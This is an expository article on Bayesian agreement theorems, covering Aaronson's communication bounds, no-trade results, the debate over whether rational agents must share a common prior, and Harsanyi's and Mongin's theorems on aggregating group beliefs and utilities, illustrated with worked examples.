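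The argument starts from the fact that, when agents share a common prior and A has told B its estimate, A should expect B's next estimate to equal it on average. The quantity's average over all the states in which A would have announced the same number is that number. B's new estimates are averages over smaller pieces of the same set of states, so they average to the same number. In the build example, A announces 0.5625 after an alarming log. A thinks that B will move to 0.79 with probability 0.53, if B's log is alarming too, and to 0.30 with probability 0.47. Before rounding, these average 0.5625. Aaronson points out that human conversation is very different, since someone who tells a sceptical friend that an event is 90% likely would not expect the friend's next estimate to average 90%.

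B's new estimate is therefore A's announced number plus a deviation that averages zero. Adding such a deviation to a number raises the average square by exactly the average squared deviation. If the deviation is greater than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². The same applies to A's estimate when B replies. But the square of a number between 0 and 1 is never more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps. In the build example, the average square is 0.136 for A's estimate before A speaks and 0.169 for B's estimate afterwards. It rises no further, because B then has the equivalent of both logs and its reply passes them on to A.

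Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough, so the limit does not depend on sending estimates with endless decimal places. Both agents track the estimate of an imagined bystander who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of its own. Each agent says "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the bystander's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), although the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson made no effort to reduce.

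For some problems, agents who announce their estimates in turn need almost 1/ε² messages, because each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. In the family of such cases that Aaronson constructed, two short messages are enough if the agents send each other several pieces of their evidence at once, adding more random noise to each successive piece. Aaronson leaves open how many bits the best possible method needs in the worst case. For more than two agents, he gives a bound of order Nd²/(δε²) messages, where N is the number of agents and d is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another.

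Aaronson's guarantee covers only what the agents should expect under their shared prior. If that prior gives a tiny probability to the actual state, the conversation may take far longer. The bound counts messages only until the agents' estimates first come close, and the estimates may separate again, as in the 80-state example. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two agents can agree quickly on a badly wrong number if their shared prior is bad. The proof also assumes that both agents update exactly by Bayes' rule.

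### Trade

The averaging argument also limits when agents can profit by trading on private evidence. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered risk-averse traders who have already traded until no further exchange could benefit one of them without harming another, and who then each receive private evidence. The traders may start with different probabilities for the events that affect their wealth, but they must agree on how likely each piece of evidence is given each of those events. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading, then every trader is indifferent to it. If all the traders are strictly averse to risk, the only such trade is no trade at all. The traders no longer have any reason to trade for insurance, so they could only hope to win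 a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is evidence that the bet is a bad one. In one of their examples, two traders each see a two-thirds chance of winning a one-dollar bet, and both accept it. If each instead works out what evidence would lead the other to accept, and expects the other to do the same, both would bet in only one case, where each has an even chance of winning.

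### Nearly common knowledge

Aumann's theorem requires exact common knowledge, which agents who exchange messages over an unreliable channel may never have. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove that agents who fall slightly short of common knowledge can disagree only slightly. If a slight shortfall allowed any amount of disagreement, the theorem would have little bearing on real agents.

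Their definition has two margins, also written δ and ε but unrelated to Aaronson's. A fact is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on a set of states S if two conditions hold. First, each agent can recognize S almost exactly, meaning that some union of the agent's cells differs from S only by states whose total probability is at most δ times that of S. Second, the fact holds throughout S except on states whose total probability is at most ε times that of S. When both margins are zero, this is ordinary common knowledge.

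Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that A's posterior is x and B's is y. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that, as long as 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, x and y differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ).

If both margins are 0.01, the posteriors can differ by at most about 0.03, and if both are 0.1, by at most about 0.27. If both are zero, the posteriors must be equal, as Aumann proved.

The nine-state example shows how loose this bound can be. In states 1 to 4, before anyone speaks, A's posterior is 1/3 and B's is 1/2, so take these states as S. B recognizes S exactly, since 1234 is one of its cells. A's nearest match is 123, which misses one state in four, so δ is 1/4 and ε is 0. The bound allows a gap of 0.4, while the actual gap is 1/6.

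The paper also covers agents who know each other's posteriors only approximately. If it is common knowledge that A's posterior lies in one range and B's in another, the two ranges must overlap. This version matters when evidence is a continuous measurement, because any exact posterior may then have probability zero.

Economists had proved similar results earlier. Dov Monderer and Samet replaced knowledge with a high degree of belief: everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. They showed that agents whose posteriors are common belief in this sense must approximately agree. Pawlowitsch and colleagues show how to convert a somewhat weaker form of common belief into their own notion and back, with a p of 0.95 corresponding to margins of about 0.053 each. Their version also covers continuous sets of states,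 while the earlier results applied only to countable ones.

They also consider the case where A and B keep telling each other their current estimates, but random noise distorts every number. If the variance of the noise never exceeds ε, the average squared difference between the agents' final estimates is at most 2√(εV), where V is the variance of the quantity under the prior. For an event with a prior probability of 0.30, such as the build failure, V is 0.21. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then allows a typical difference (the square root of the average squared difference) of up to about 0.10, ten times the size of the noise. Noise a tenth as large still allows about 0.03, because the maximum typical difference shrinks only with the square root of the noise's standard deviation.

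## Whether rational agents must start from the same prior

Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound require a common prior. If the Harsanyi doctrine is true, all rational agents have the same prior, so two of them can never have common knowledge that their probabilities differ. If it is false, the theorems cover only agents who happen to have a common prior, and other rational agents can have common knowledge that their probabilities differ.

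### The argument for the doctrine

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If two rational agents assign different probabilities to an event, there must be a reason for the difference.
- The only legitimate reason is a difference in their information.
- Therefore, if the agents lost all the information that separates them, they would assign the same probabilities, and those probabilities are their common prior.

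Aumann (1987) argues in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that people who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for different probabilities. This conclusion also relies on the unstated premise that agents who lost their information would still have definite probabilities, which some economists doubt.

### Whether a difference needs a reason

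The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. He stated seven axioms about an agent's preferences among actions whose results depend on the unknown state of the world, and proved that every agent who satisfies them maximizes expected utility. The axioms apply to one agent at a time, so two agents who have seen no evidence can both satisfy all seven even if one gives a build a 0.30 chance of failing and the other gives it 0.50. The claim that rational agents must start from the same prior therefore needs a principle beyond Savage's axioms.

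According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi held that rationality can single out the probabilities a decision-maker may use in a given situation. His criteria included simplicity and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. But the probabilities that indifference assigns depend on how an agent lists the possibilities. An agent that lists "the build fails" and "the build succeeds" gives failure a probability of 1/2, while one that lists "it fails to compile", "it fails a test" and "it succeeds" gives failure 2/3.

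Hédoin sees a further difficulty with events that depend on what people do. Suppose Ann accepts certain criteria for choosing priors and wants to know how likely Bob is to sell his shares. Bob's decision depends on his own prior, including his opinion of what Ann will do. The criteria lead Ann to the right probability only if Bob uses them too, and she must judge for herself whether he does. Hédoin concludes that rationality cannot fix one prior about social events unless everyone already accepts the same criteria. He finds agreement more plausible for lotteries and for natural events that recur often, although even a lottery player's estimate of the odds depends on a belief that the lottery is fair.

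The premise also conflates two demands. An agent may need a reason for choosing 0.30, but it does not follow that it needs a reason for differing from an agent that chose 0.50. If several priors are equally defensible, two agents can choose different ones without either making a mistake, even though nothing justifies the difference. A defender of the doctrine has to show that only one prior is defensible.

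### Probabilities and tastes

Economists let people have different utilities without asking for a reason. Savage derives both utilities and probabilities from the same preferences, so Aumann himself asked in 1987 why only utilities should differ between people. Morris repeated the question almost word for word in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995).

Aumann answered that utilities express tastes, and nobody can have an "unbiased" taste, but people do try to form unbiased probabilities. They criticize each other for wishful thinking, and they ask experts how likely something is but not what to enjoy. This is a good reason to think that some standard applies to probabilities but not to tastes. It is a weaker reason to think that only one prior meets the standard, since two experts can disagree without either of them thinking wishfully. Savage's theory already excludes wishful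 thinking, because one of his axioms roughly requires that an agent's probability for an event not depend on the prize attached to it. Probabilities that satisfy this axiom can still differ between people.

Aumann suggested that Savage might have accepted one more axiom, that risk-averse agents with exactly the same information never bet against each other when rationality is common knowledge. He admitted that this was speculation, because as far as he knew Savage never dealt formally with more than one decision-maker. Anyone who believes that rational people can have different priors will reject the axiom, because people with different priors would sometimes want to bet against each other.

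Other defenses are practical. One is that without common priors economists could explain anything, by choosing whatever priors produce the behavior they observe. Aumann's 1987 paper contains a striking example, a game in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Center | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

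The row player can guarantee a gain of at least 1 by choosing Top, and the column player can guarantee a loss of at most 1 by choosing Left. Rational players with a common prior will make these choices. With different priors, both players might instead expect the outcome to be one of the four boxes at the lower right, with the row player giving the two boxes marked 9 a combined probability of 2/3 and the column player giving them 1/3. Each then expects to win 3, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. Neither wants to switch, because the row player expects only 2 from Top and the column player expects only 2 from Left. Aumann adds that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), suitable priors let each player expect nearly the highest payoff in the game.

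The example shows how much freedom economists gain if they leave the priors unspecified. Once someone states the two priors, however, the game has a definite prediction, so a model with different priors can still be informative. Economists face the same problem with utilities, and they handle it by restricting them, for example by assuming that people are averse to risk. Hellman, following Morris, argues that dropping the common prior does not mean that anything can happen. He shows, for example, that agents with similar priors can openly disagree only by a little.

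Hédoin reports Morris's view that most justifications of the assumption are pragmatic. One that Hédoin mentions is that some economists prefer to represent differences in priors as mistakes in handling information or as differences in utility, both of which are possible. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, proved that letting players make mistakes in handling information is equivalent to letting their priors differ. A typical mistake is to take information at face value, without considering what one would have observed in other states. For example, if a monitor reports only faults, an agent makes this mistake when it learns nothing from the absence of a report. The result gives economists a reason to use different priors when they model people who make mistakes, but it has little bearing on whether perfectly rational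 agents could also have different priors.

The translation into utilities works because only the product of each probability and its utility affects a choice. With the utilities from the build example (10 for shipping a working build and −20 for shipping one that fails), an agent that gives failure a probability of 0.50 expects −5 from shipping. An agent with a probability of 0.25 and utilities of about 6.67 and −40 gets the same total and would choose the same actions. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that the translation can give agents common priors but can just as easily give them different ones, so it favors neither. The translation also loses the distinction between thinking a failure unlikely and caring less about failures.

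### An earlier stage that never happened

It is easy to imagine an agent without the information in a log it read this morning, but much harder to imagine it without everything that made it what it is. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguished two readings of a model that contains a prior. On one reading, the players actually held the prior at some earlier time and have since received private information. On the other, the model is only a compact way to write down the players' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a by-product of the notation.

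Gul disputed the claim in Aumann's 1987 paper that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of a Bayesian view of the world. He argued that neither reading of the prior supports it. If the prior is a by-product of notation, there is no earlier stage for the common prior assumption to describe. If the players really held the prior at an earlier stage, the assumption has a meaning, but Bayesian reasoning does not require that they had the same beliefs then, or that they knew each other's beliefs. They would also have needed probabilities for their own later choices, which Gul thought problematic.

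The no-bet condition of Bonanno and Nehring partly answers Gul, because it gives the assumption a meaning that refers only to present beliefs. But it does not explain why rational agents should have beliefs that meet it.

Aumann replied in 1998 with *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul*. As Hédoin explains the argument, Aumann considered a family of situations in which the same agents have more or less information. If the family contains a situation, it also contains every situation in which some of the agents know less. Aumann assumed that agents with the same information have the same probabilities, and that when one agent learns something, that agent updates by Bayes' rule and the other agents' probabilities don't change.

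These assumptions imply a common prior. Suppose that A and B have each read a log. The family must contain a situation in which neither has read anything. In that situation they have the same information, so they have the same probabilities, P. If A then reads its log, its posterior is P conditioned on that log, and B still holds P. When B reads its log, its posterior is P conditioned on its own log. So P is a common prior for the situation the agents are actually in.

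Aumann did not require the situation without logs to have existed. He wrote that axiomatic arguments depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He had a point, since Savage's theory also relies on an agent's preferences among bets that nobody will ever offer.

Hédoin calls this defense formal and even tautological. Its first assumption, that agents with the same information have the same probabilities, already contains the common prior assumption, so the theorem will not persuade anyone who doubts it. He thinks the most charitable reading is that Aumann was defending economists' method of explaining behavior by differences in information. Economists have reasons for choosing this method, but those reasons have nothing to do with Bayesian rationality. Hédoin also objects to Aumann's remark that there is no evidence that people can have different priors and know it.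 He thinks it is fairly easy to find people who have the same information and still disagree, such as in sports betting.

The charge of tautology seems right about the justification but a little harsh on the theorem, which shows that Gul's worry about the missing stage is not the deepest problem. Anyone who accepts that equally informed agents must agree, even in imaginary situations, can construct the prior without any history, while those who reject this would still reject it if the earlier stage had occurred.

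On Hédoin's own account, rationality does not require a common prior. People may have one because they belong to the same community and know that they do, or because they reason alike and expect each other to. For example, a driver who sees a red light can conclude that cross traffic will go, but only by assuming that other drivers draw the same conclusion from it. Hédoin proves that players who reason symmetrically in this way behave as they would in a model with a common prior. On this account, a common prior depends on the agents' history, and agents without the relevant history may lack one.

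### Priors switched at birth

In the argument from arbitrariness, Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If someone names a teacher or a group of friends, he goes back to the time before that influence, when the two had the same prior, and treats the influence as evidence that one of them has conditioned on. The economists Tyler Cowen and Hanson take this reasoning to its limit, where only differences in DNA at conception remain. A person who knows that different genes would have led to the opposite opinion has little reason to trust the one they have. For all anyone knows, Aaronson writes, their prior was "switched by accident" with someone else's at birth.

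The step back in time is circular because it assumes that two people had the same prior before the first influence they can name. It also assumes that every influence works as evidence. A teacher can pass on a fact, but can also change how much weight a student gives to facts of some kind, which is not an update by Bayes' rule. The thought about switching does not depend on either assumption, and Hanson turned it into a theorem.

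In a standard model, the priors are the same in every state, so no agent can be uncertain about anyone's prior or consider the probability of having received a different one. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, therefore built a larger model in which each state combines an ordinary state of the world with an assignment of priors to agents. Each agent has a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over these larger states, which describes what the agent would consider reasonable to believe before the priors were assigned. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

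He then required each agent's prior and pre-prior to fit together, a condition he called pre-rationality. If q is agent i's pre-prior and p₁, ..., pₙ are the priors that the agents received, then for every ordinary event E,

q(E | p₁, ..., pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

When an agent conditions its pre-prior on who received which prior, the result must equal its own prior. This holds whatever priors the other agents received, so once the agent takes its own prior into account, theirs give it no further information about an event E.

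In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ann's prior probability that it is infinite is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. Ann's pre-prior then gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.8 if she received 0.8 and Bob received 0.3, but a probability of 0.3 if the two priors were swapped. Ann must therefore believe that the size of the universe is connected with which of them received which prior. If she thought a swap was equally likely in an infinite universe and a finite one, the two probabilities would be equal.

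But by Mendel's rules, siblings get their genes at random from the same parents, so if optimism depends on genes, nobody is more likely to inherit it in circumstances where it is justified. Hanson thinks the usual theories of culture don't justify different priors either, because they don't suggest that some children are better than others at picking up true beliefs from the adults around them. So a pre-rational agent that accepts ordinary science about its origins cannot keep a prior that individual variation has made different from other people's.

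This conclusion is conditional. Pre-rational agents may have different priors if each believes that its own came from a process that tracks the truth better, in which case they will also disagree about the origins of their priors. Hanson shows what that disagreement commits them to and how hard it is to defend, but he does not show that they must have a common prior.

The argument also assumes that reason requires pre-rationality. Wei Dai, who reviewed Hanson's paper, doubted that it does. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, discusses his example, in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat that flip as evidence about all other coins, which it is not. The robot can keep its beliefs without breaking any law of probability.

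The post agrees with Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the coin-flip robot, but also with Wei Dai's complaint that pre-rationality doesn't tell the robot how to fix the problem. The post also describes a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can program it to undo a change when it finds evidence of a hit, because most of its beliefs are undamaged and can be used to judge the rest. The coin-flip robot has no undamaged beliefs to judge by, and neither does a person whose whole prior had an arbitrary origin. It is also unclear why an agent should obey a pre-prior, since no actual agent holds it as a belief.

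An arbitrary origin may discredit a prior without showing which prior should replace it. Hanson suggests that it may be acceptable for a prior to depend on the average attitudes of the species, but someone who has lost confidence in their own prior has no obvious reason to think the average is more accurate. The argument also raises Morris's question again, because tastes have arbitrary origins too. Wei Dai thought that if pre-rationality applied to probabilities, it would also apply to utilities, but Hanson disagreed. According to the LessWrong post, it is reasonable to average beliefs with someone when only genetic chance explains the difference, but not to average values, though the post doesn't explain why the two cases differ.

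### Learning from shared data

Whether rational agents must start from the same prior matters much less if agents with different priors always reach similar beliefs after seeing enough of the same evidence. According to Aumann, Savage liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations.

Suppose A gives an event odds of 3 to 7, B gives it odds of 9 to 1, and both see eight independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the event is true. Both multiply their odds by 3⁸, or 6,561. A's odds become about 2,800 to 1 and B's about 59,000 to 1, so both probabilities are above 0.999. B's odds are still 21 times A's, as they were at the start, but near certainty a 21-fold difference in odds is a tiny difference in probability.

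In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general theorem about agents who start from different priors. If the agents agree about which events have probability zero, including events that only an infinite series of observations could settle, then as they observe the same things, their forecasts of all future observations almost surely become arbitrarily close.

The theorem is about forecasts of observations, and agents can agree on those while disagreeing about what the observations mean. Suppose that A and B want to know whether a pump is faulty, and both begin at 0.50. A sensor on the pump shows red or green every minute. If the sensor is wired correctly, it shows red 70% of the time when the pump is faulty and 30% of the time when it is sound. If it is wired backwards, these figures change places. A is 90% sure that the wiring is correct, while B is 90%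 sure that it is backwards. They see the same readings:

| Shared readings | A: pump faulty | B: pump faulty | Both: next reading red |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 red | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 7 red out of 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 70 red out of 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

After a hundred readings, both agents are practically certain that the sensor shows red 70% of the time. Either the pump is faulty and the sensor is wired correctly, or the pump is working and the sensor is wired incorrectly. The readings are equally likely in both cases, so the agents have to rely on their prior opinions about the wiring, and more readings won't help them tell which case is true. Neither agent had ruled out any possibility, and they agreed about the pump until the data arrived.

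Both agents could have predicted that they would end up far apart, but not which of them would end up with the higher probability. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that on the standard Bayesian assumptions predictable polarization is irrational, whatever an agent's background beliefs. A and B do not break this rule, because before the first reading A thinks its own probability is equally likely to end near 0.90 or near 0.10, so on average it expects no change.

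The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that much smaller doubts can have the same effect. Suppose both agents now know the sensor is wired correctly but expect different rates of red readings. A expects red 70% of the time if the pump is faulty and 30% if it is sound, while B expects 90% and 10%. If they were sure of these figures, 70 red readings in 100 would make both practically certain of a fault. Suppose instead that each allows a 1% chance that its figures are wrong, in which case it considers every rate equally likely, whether or not the pump is faulty. After the same 100 readings, A's probability of a fault is 0.999 and B's is 0.50. The readings fit neither of B's expected rates, so B concludes that its figures were wrong. The readings then give it no evidence about the pump, and its probability of a fault is the same as before the readings.

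Doubts do not always have this effect. If B thought that the true rates were probably very close to 90% and 10%, with the probability falling off steeply further away, as on a bell curve, then 70% would still be strong evidence of a fault. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that the outcome depends on the probabilities agents assign to possibilities they consider very unlikely. Two agents can hold almost identical views about the evidence and still differ in these probabilities, without having had any occasion to notice.

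An appeal to learning therefore cannot replace a common prior, because it assumes that the agents already largely agree about what the evidence means. A common prior would provide that agreement, since it covers both the state of the pump and the meaning of the sensor's readings.

### Agents with separate histories

Two agents can each be consistent and still have different priors. Arguing that rationality requires a common prior takes a further principle, either that equally informed agents should agree or that an agent's prior must fit its beliefs about where that prior came from. Both principles have some appeal, and reasonable people reject both. Without them, whether agents with separate histories have a common prior is a factual question about how they formed their beliefs. Copies of one model are unusual because their common origin is on record.

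Economists also disagree about where an agent's information begins. The abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality* allows "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. On that reading, almost no example of people who seem to disagree on the same evidence can refute Aumann's doctrine, because those people never had the same information. But the prior then describes the beliefs of an agent with no genes and no upbringing, and no one can find out what such an agent believes. To use this prior, two people would have to judge how likely each of their upbringings was in every possible state of the world, and they might disagree about that as well.

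Sharing a prior would also not be enough if the agents did not know what it was. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* distinguishes the claim that rational agents update one prior from the claim that they know, or commonly know, what that prior is. An argument for the first claim may not support the second. In the dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, a listener must know the speaker's prior to interpret an announcement. Two strangers who could not identify their common prior would not know what evidence lay behind each other's probabilities.

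## When a group can have one utility function and one set of probabilities

Members of a household, a board or a government may have to choose together even when they hold different probabilities. Economists usually model such a group as one expected-utility maximizer. Several theorems show that this model fits only if the members share probabilities or utilities, one member's opinions replace everyone else's, or the group can overrule a choice that all its members favor.

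### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955, twelve years before his work on games with incomplete information. The options in his theorem are lotteries with known probabilities, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another, so the members cannot disagree about how likely anything is. Every member maximizes expected utility, and so does the group. The group is connected to its members by a form of the Pareto condition: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function u₀ is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

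u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ + b

Mongin derives the theorem as follows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Each option gives two members a pair of expected utilities. If two options give the same pair, both members are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the pair. Now suppose a coin, fair or biased, decides between two options. For each member and for the group, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two options' expected utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. A function of the pair that preserves all such averages must be a weighted sum of the two members' expected utilities plus a constant.

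Indifference alone would allow negative weights. If the group must also like one option at least as much as another whenever all its members do, the weights can all be zero or more. If the group must also prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, every weight is positive. The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights. Harsanyi thought his result supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest total well-being. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes the objection that a utility function that describes someone's choices may not measure their well-being.

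Suppose A and B both give the build a 0.30 chance of failing but now have different utilities. A still values shipping a working build at 10 and a failing one at −20. B is more cautious and values them at 4 and −40. Both value holding at 0. A expects 1 from shipping and B expects −9.2. A group that weights them equally values the two outcomes at 7 and −30, so it expects 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 30 = −4.1, which is the average of 1 and −9.2. The group's expected utility equals the average of its members' because all three calculations use the same probability.

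### When the members' probabilities differ

The economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that the theorem fails when members don't share probabilities. In his setting, the options are Savage's acts, which assign an outcome to each state, and each member evaluates them with its own probability function.

With two members, Harsanyi's argument still makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. But an expected utility is itself a sum over states. Consider one state s, in which an act produces the outcome x. Apart from a constant, its contributions to the two sides must satisfy

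p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x)

for every outcome x. The right-hand side mixes the members' utilities in the ratio a₁p₁(s) to a₂p₂(s). If the weights are equal and the members give s probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the group has to count member 1's utilities four times as heavily as member 2's when s occurs. If there is only one other state, it has to do the reverse there. But the group has a single utility function, which is the same in every state, so this is impossible.

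The problem does not arise in three cases. If one weight is zero, the group copies the probabilities and utilities of the other member, whom economists call a dictator. If the members have the same probabilities, the ratio is the same in every state, which is Harsanyi's case. If they have the same utilities, the ratio varies but makes no difference, because any mixture of two identical functions is that same function.

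Mongin's result for two members assumes that the members and the group all maximize expected utility, with utilities that do not depend on the state. It also assumes that the members' probabilities differ and that neither utility function is a rescaling of the other, even one that reverses the order of the outcomes. The group can then satisfy the Pareto condition only by copying one member's probabilities and utilities. Even that violates the stricter condition, because the group would be indifferent whenever the copied member was, including when the other member had a preference.

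In larger groups, if no member's probability function is a weighted combination of the others', the group must copy some member's utilities. If for each member there are two lotteries that only that member has a preference between, the group must copy some member's probabilities. When both conditions hold, it must copy both from the same member. Mongin also notes that other solutions may exist when the members' opinions are not independent in this way (*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, 1993, the working paper behind his 1995 article).

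Identical utilities are the exception because linear pooling then never reverses a unanimous preference. Suppose that A and B both assign a utility of 10 to shipping a build that works, −20 to shipping one that fails and 0 to not shipping. A gives failure a probability of 0.20 and B gives it 0.30, so A expects 4 from shipping, B expects 1, and both want to ship. A group that uses the average probability, 0.25, expects 2.5 and also wants to ship. With one utility function, the group's expected gain under the averaged probabilities is the same weighted average of the members' expected gains, so it is positive whenever all of theirs are. But the Pareto condition is a weak test because it only covers unanimous preferences. In the original build example, A and B disagreed about shipping, so the condition didn't apply, and averaging their probabilities led to a worse decision than combining their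 evidence.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proved an earlier impossibility result about procedures for combining opinions. It assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. It also required the group to adopt any probabilities that all the members share, and to satisfy the Pareto condition. The only procedures that meet these requirements are those in which one member dictates the group's probabilities. Such a procedure must combine the members' probabilities without using their utilities, so it cannot average probabilities only when the members have the same utilities. Mongin's theorem is about one fixed set of members, so the difficulty arises even without a general procedure.

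### Spurious unanimity

The Pareto condition looks harmless, but members can agree on an act for opposite reasons. Suppose that an act produces outcome a in state s and outcome b otherwise. Two members have these opinions:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Probability of s | Expected utility of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Member 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 |

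Both prefer the act to doing nothing, which each values at 0. But one member gains exactly what the other loses in either state, so a group that weights their utilities equally values both a and b at 0 and expects 0 from the act whatever probability it gives s. The members agree on the act only because each expects to gain. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because their opposite beliefs and opposite values cancel out.

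Mongin's two-member theorem doesn't quite apply to this example, because member 2's utilities are member 1's with the signs reversed. The group can respect every unanimous preference here without completely copying either member. But it must adopt one member's utilities in full and give the other's no weight, and if it adopts member 1's, it must give s a probability of at least 0.8.

The size of the conflict is the gap between the members' average expected utility and the expected utility the group gets from averaged probabilities and averaged utilities. For two members with equal weights, the difference between their probabilities for each state is multiplied by the difference between their utilities for the act's outcome in that state. The gap is a quarter of the sum of these products. In the example, the sum is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−2) = 2.4, so the gap is 0.6. Because the gap depends on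 the product of the two differences, it is very small when the members differ only a little in both, and the group then overrules them only if they barely preferred the act. Mongin's theorem still applies when the differences are small, but breaking the Pareto condition matters much less in practice.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel's expected utility is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, more than the 0 from no duel, so both want to fight. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do not claim that anyone should stop the duel, only that the agreement gives society no reason to favor it. They also cite an example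 by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but the experts' average probabilities and average utilities favor another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

Opponents of paternalism might say that the gentlemen are entitled to take risks on their own judgment. That is a good reason to let people make their own bets, but a weaker reason to require a group to count the bet as a benefit, since at least one of the gentlemen is badly mistaken about his chances.

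### Pooling beliefs by averaging

The natural remedy for spurious unanimity is to apply the Pareto condition only where beliefs do not conflict. Gilboa and colleagues restrict it to acts whose outcomes depend on events to which all the members give the same probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that the group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probability function is a linear combination of the members' probability functions. The coefficients for the probabilities add up to one. Under further conditions they are all positive, so the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the members', which is called linear pooling.

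The condition covers only events whose probabilities the members agree on, yet it determines the group's probabilities for all other events. The proof starts with events to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. The group must also give them 1/2. Otherwise it would prefer either to get the better of two outcomes if the event happens or to get it if the event does not happen, while every member was indifferent.

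Now suppose that member 1 gives events E and F a probability of 0.8 each, and member 2 gives them 0.2 each. Because Savage's model allows states to be divided as finely as necessary, there is an event to which everyone, including the group, gives the average of their own probabilities for F and for "not E". This average is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 for member 1 and (0.2 + 0.8)/2 for member 2. Both equal 1/2, so the group must also give the new event 1/2, which requires it to give E and F the same probability. The group's probability for an event thus depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and mixing events in the same way shows that the dependence is linear.

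A later paper, *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, derives the same formula from a different restriction, testing unanimity only with beliefs that society considers reasonable.

Dietrich has two objections to this solution. The first is that members may agree about an event for conflicting reasons. In his example, voters all believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were right. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The second objection is that members with the same prior but different evidence can also agree without good reason, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance.

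His second objection is that a group which pools its members' probabilities linearly does not update by Bayes' rule. He shows this with his own version of the duel, in which the second gentleman does not mind dying. There are three states. In s₁ the first gentleman is stronger and would win. In s₂ the second is stronger and would win. In s₃ they are equally strong, but the second has a better weapon and would win. Both then learn that the second gentleman has no better weapon, which excludes s₃. The two groups weight the gentlemen equally:

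| | Utility if 1 wins | Utility if 2 wins | Probabilities of s₁, s₂, s₃ before | Value of duel before | Probabilities after | Value of duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.944, 0.056, 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.75 | 0.722, 0.278, 0 | −0.19 |
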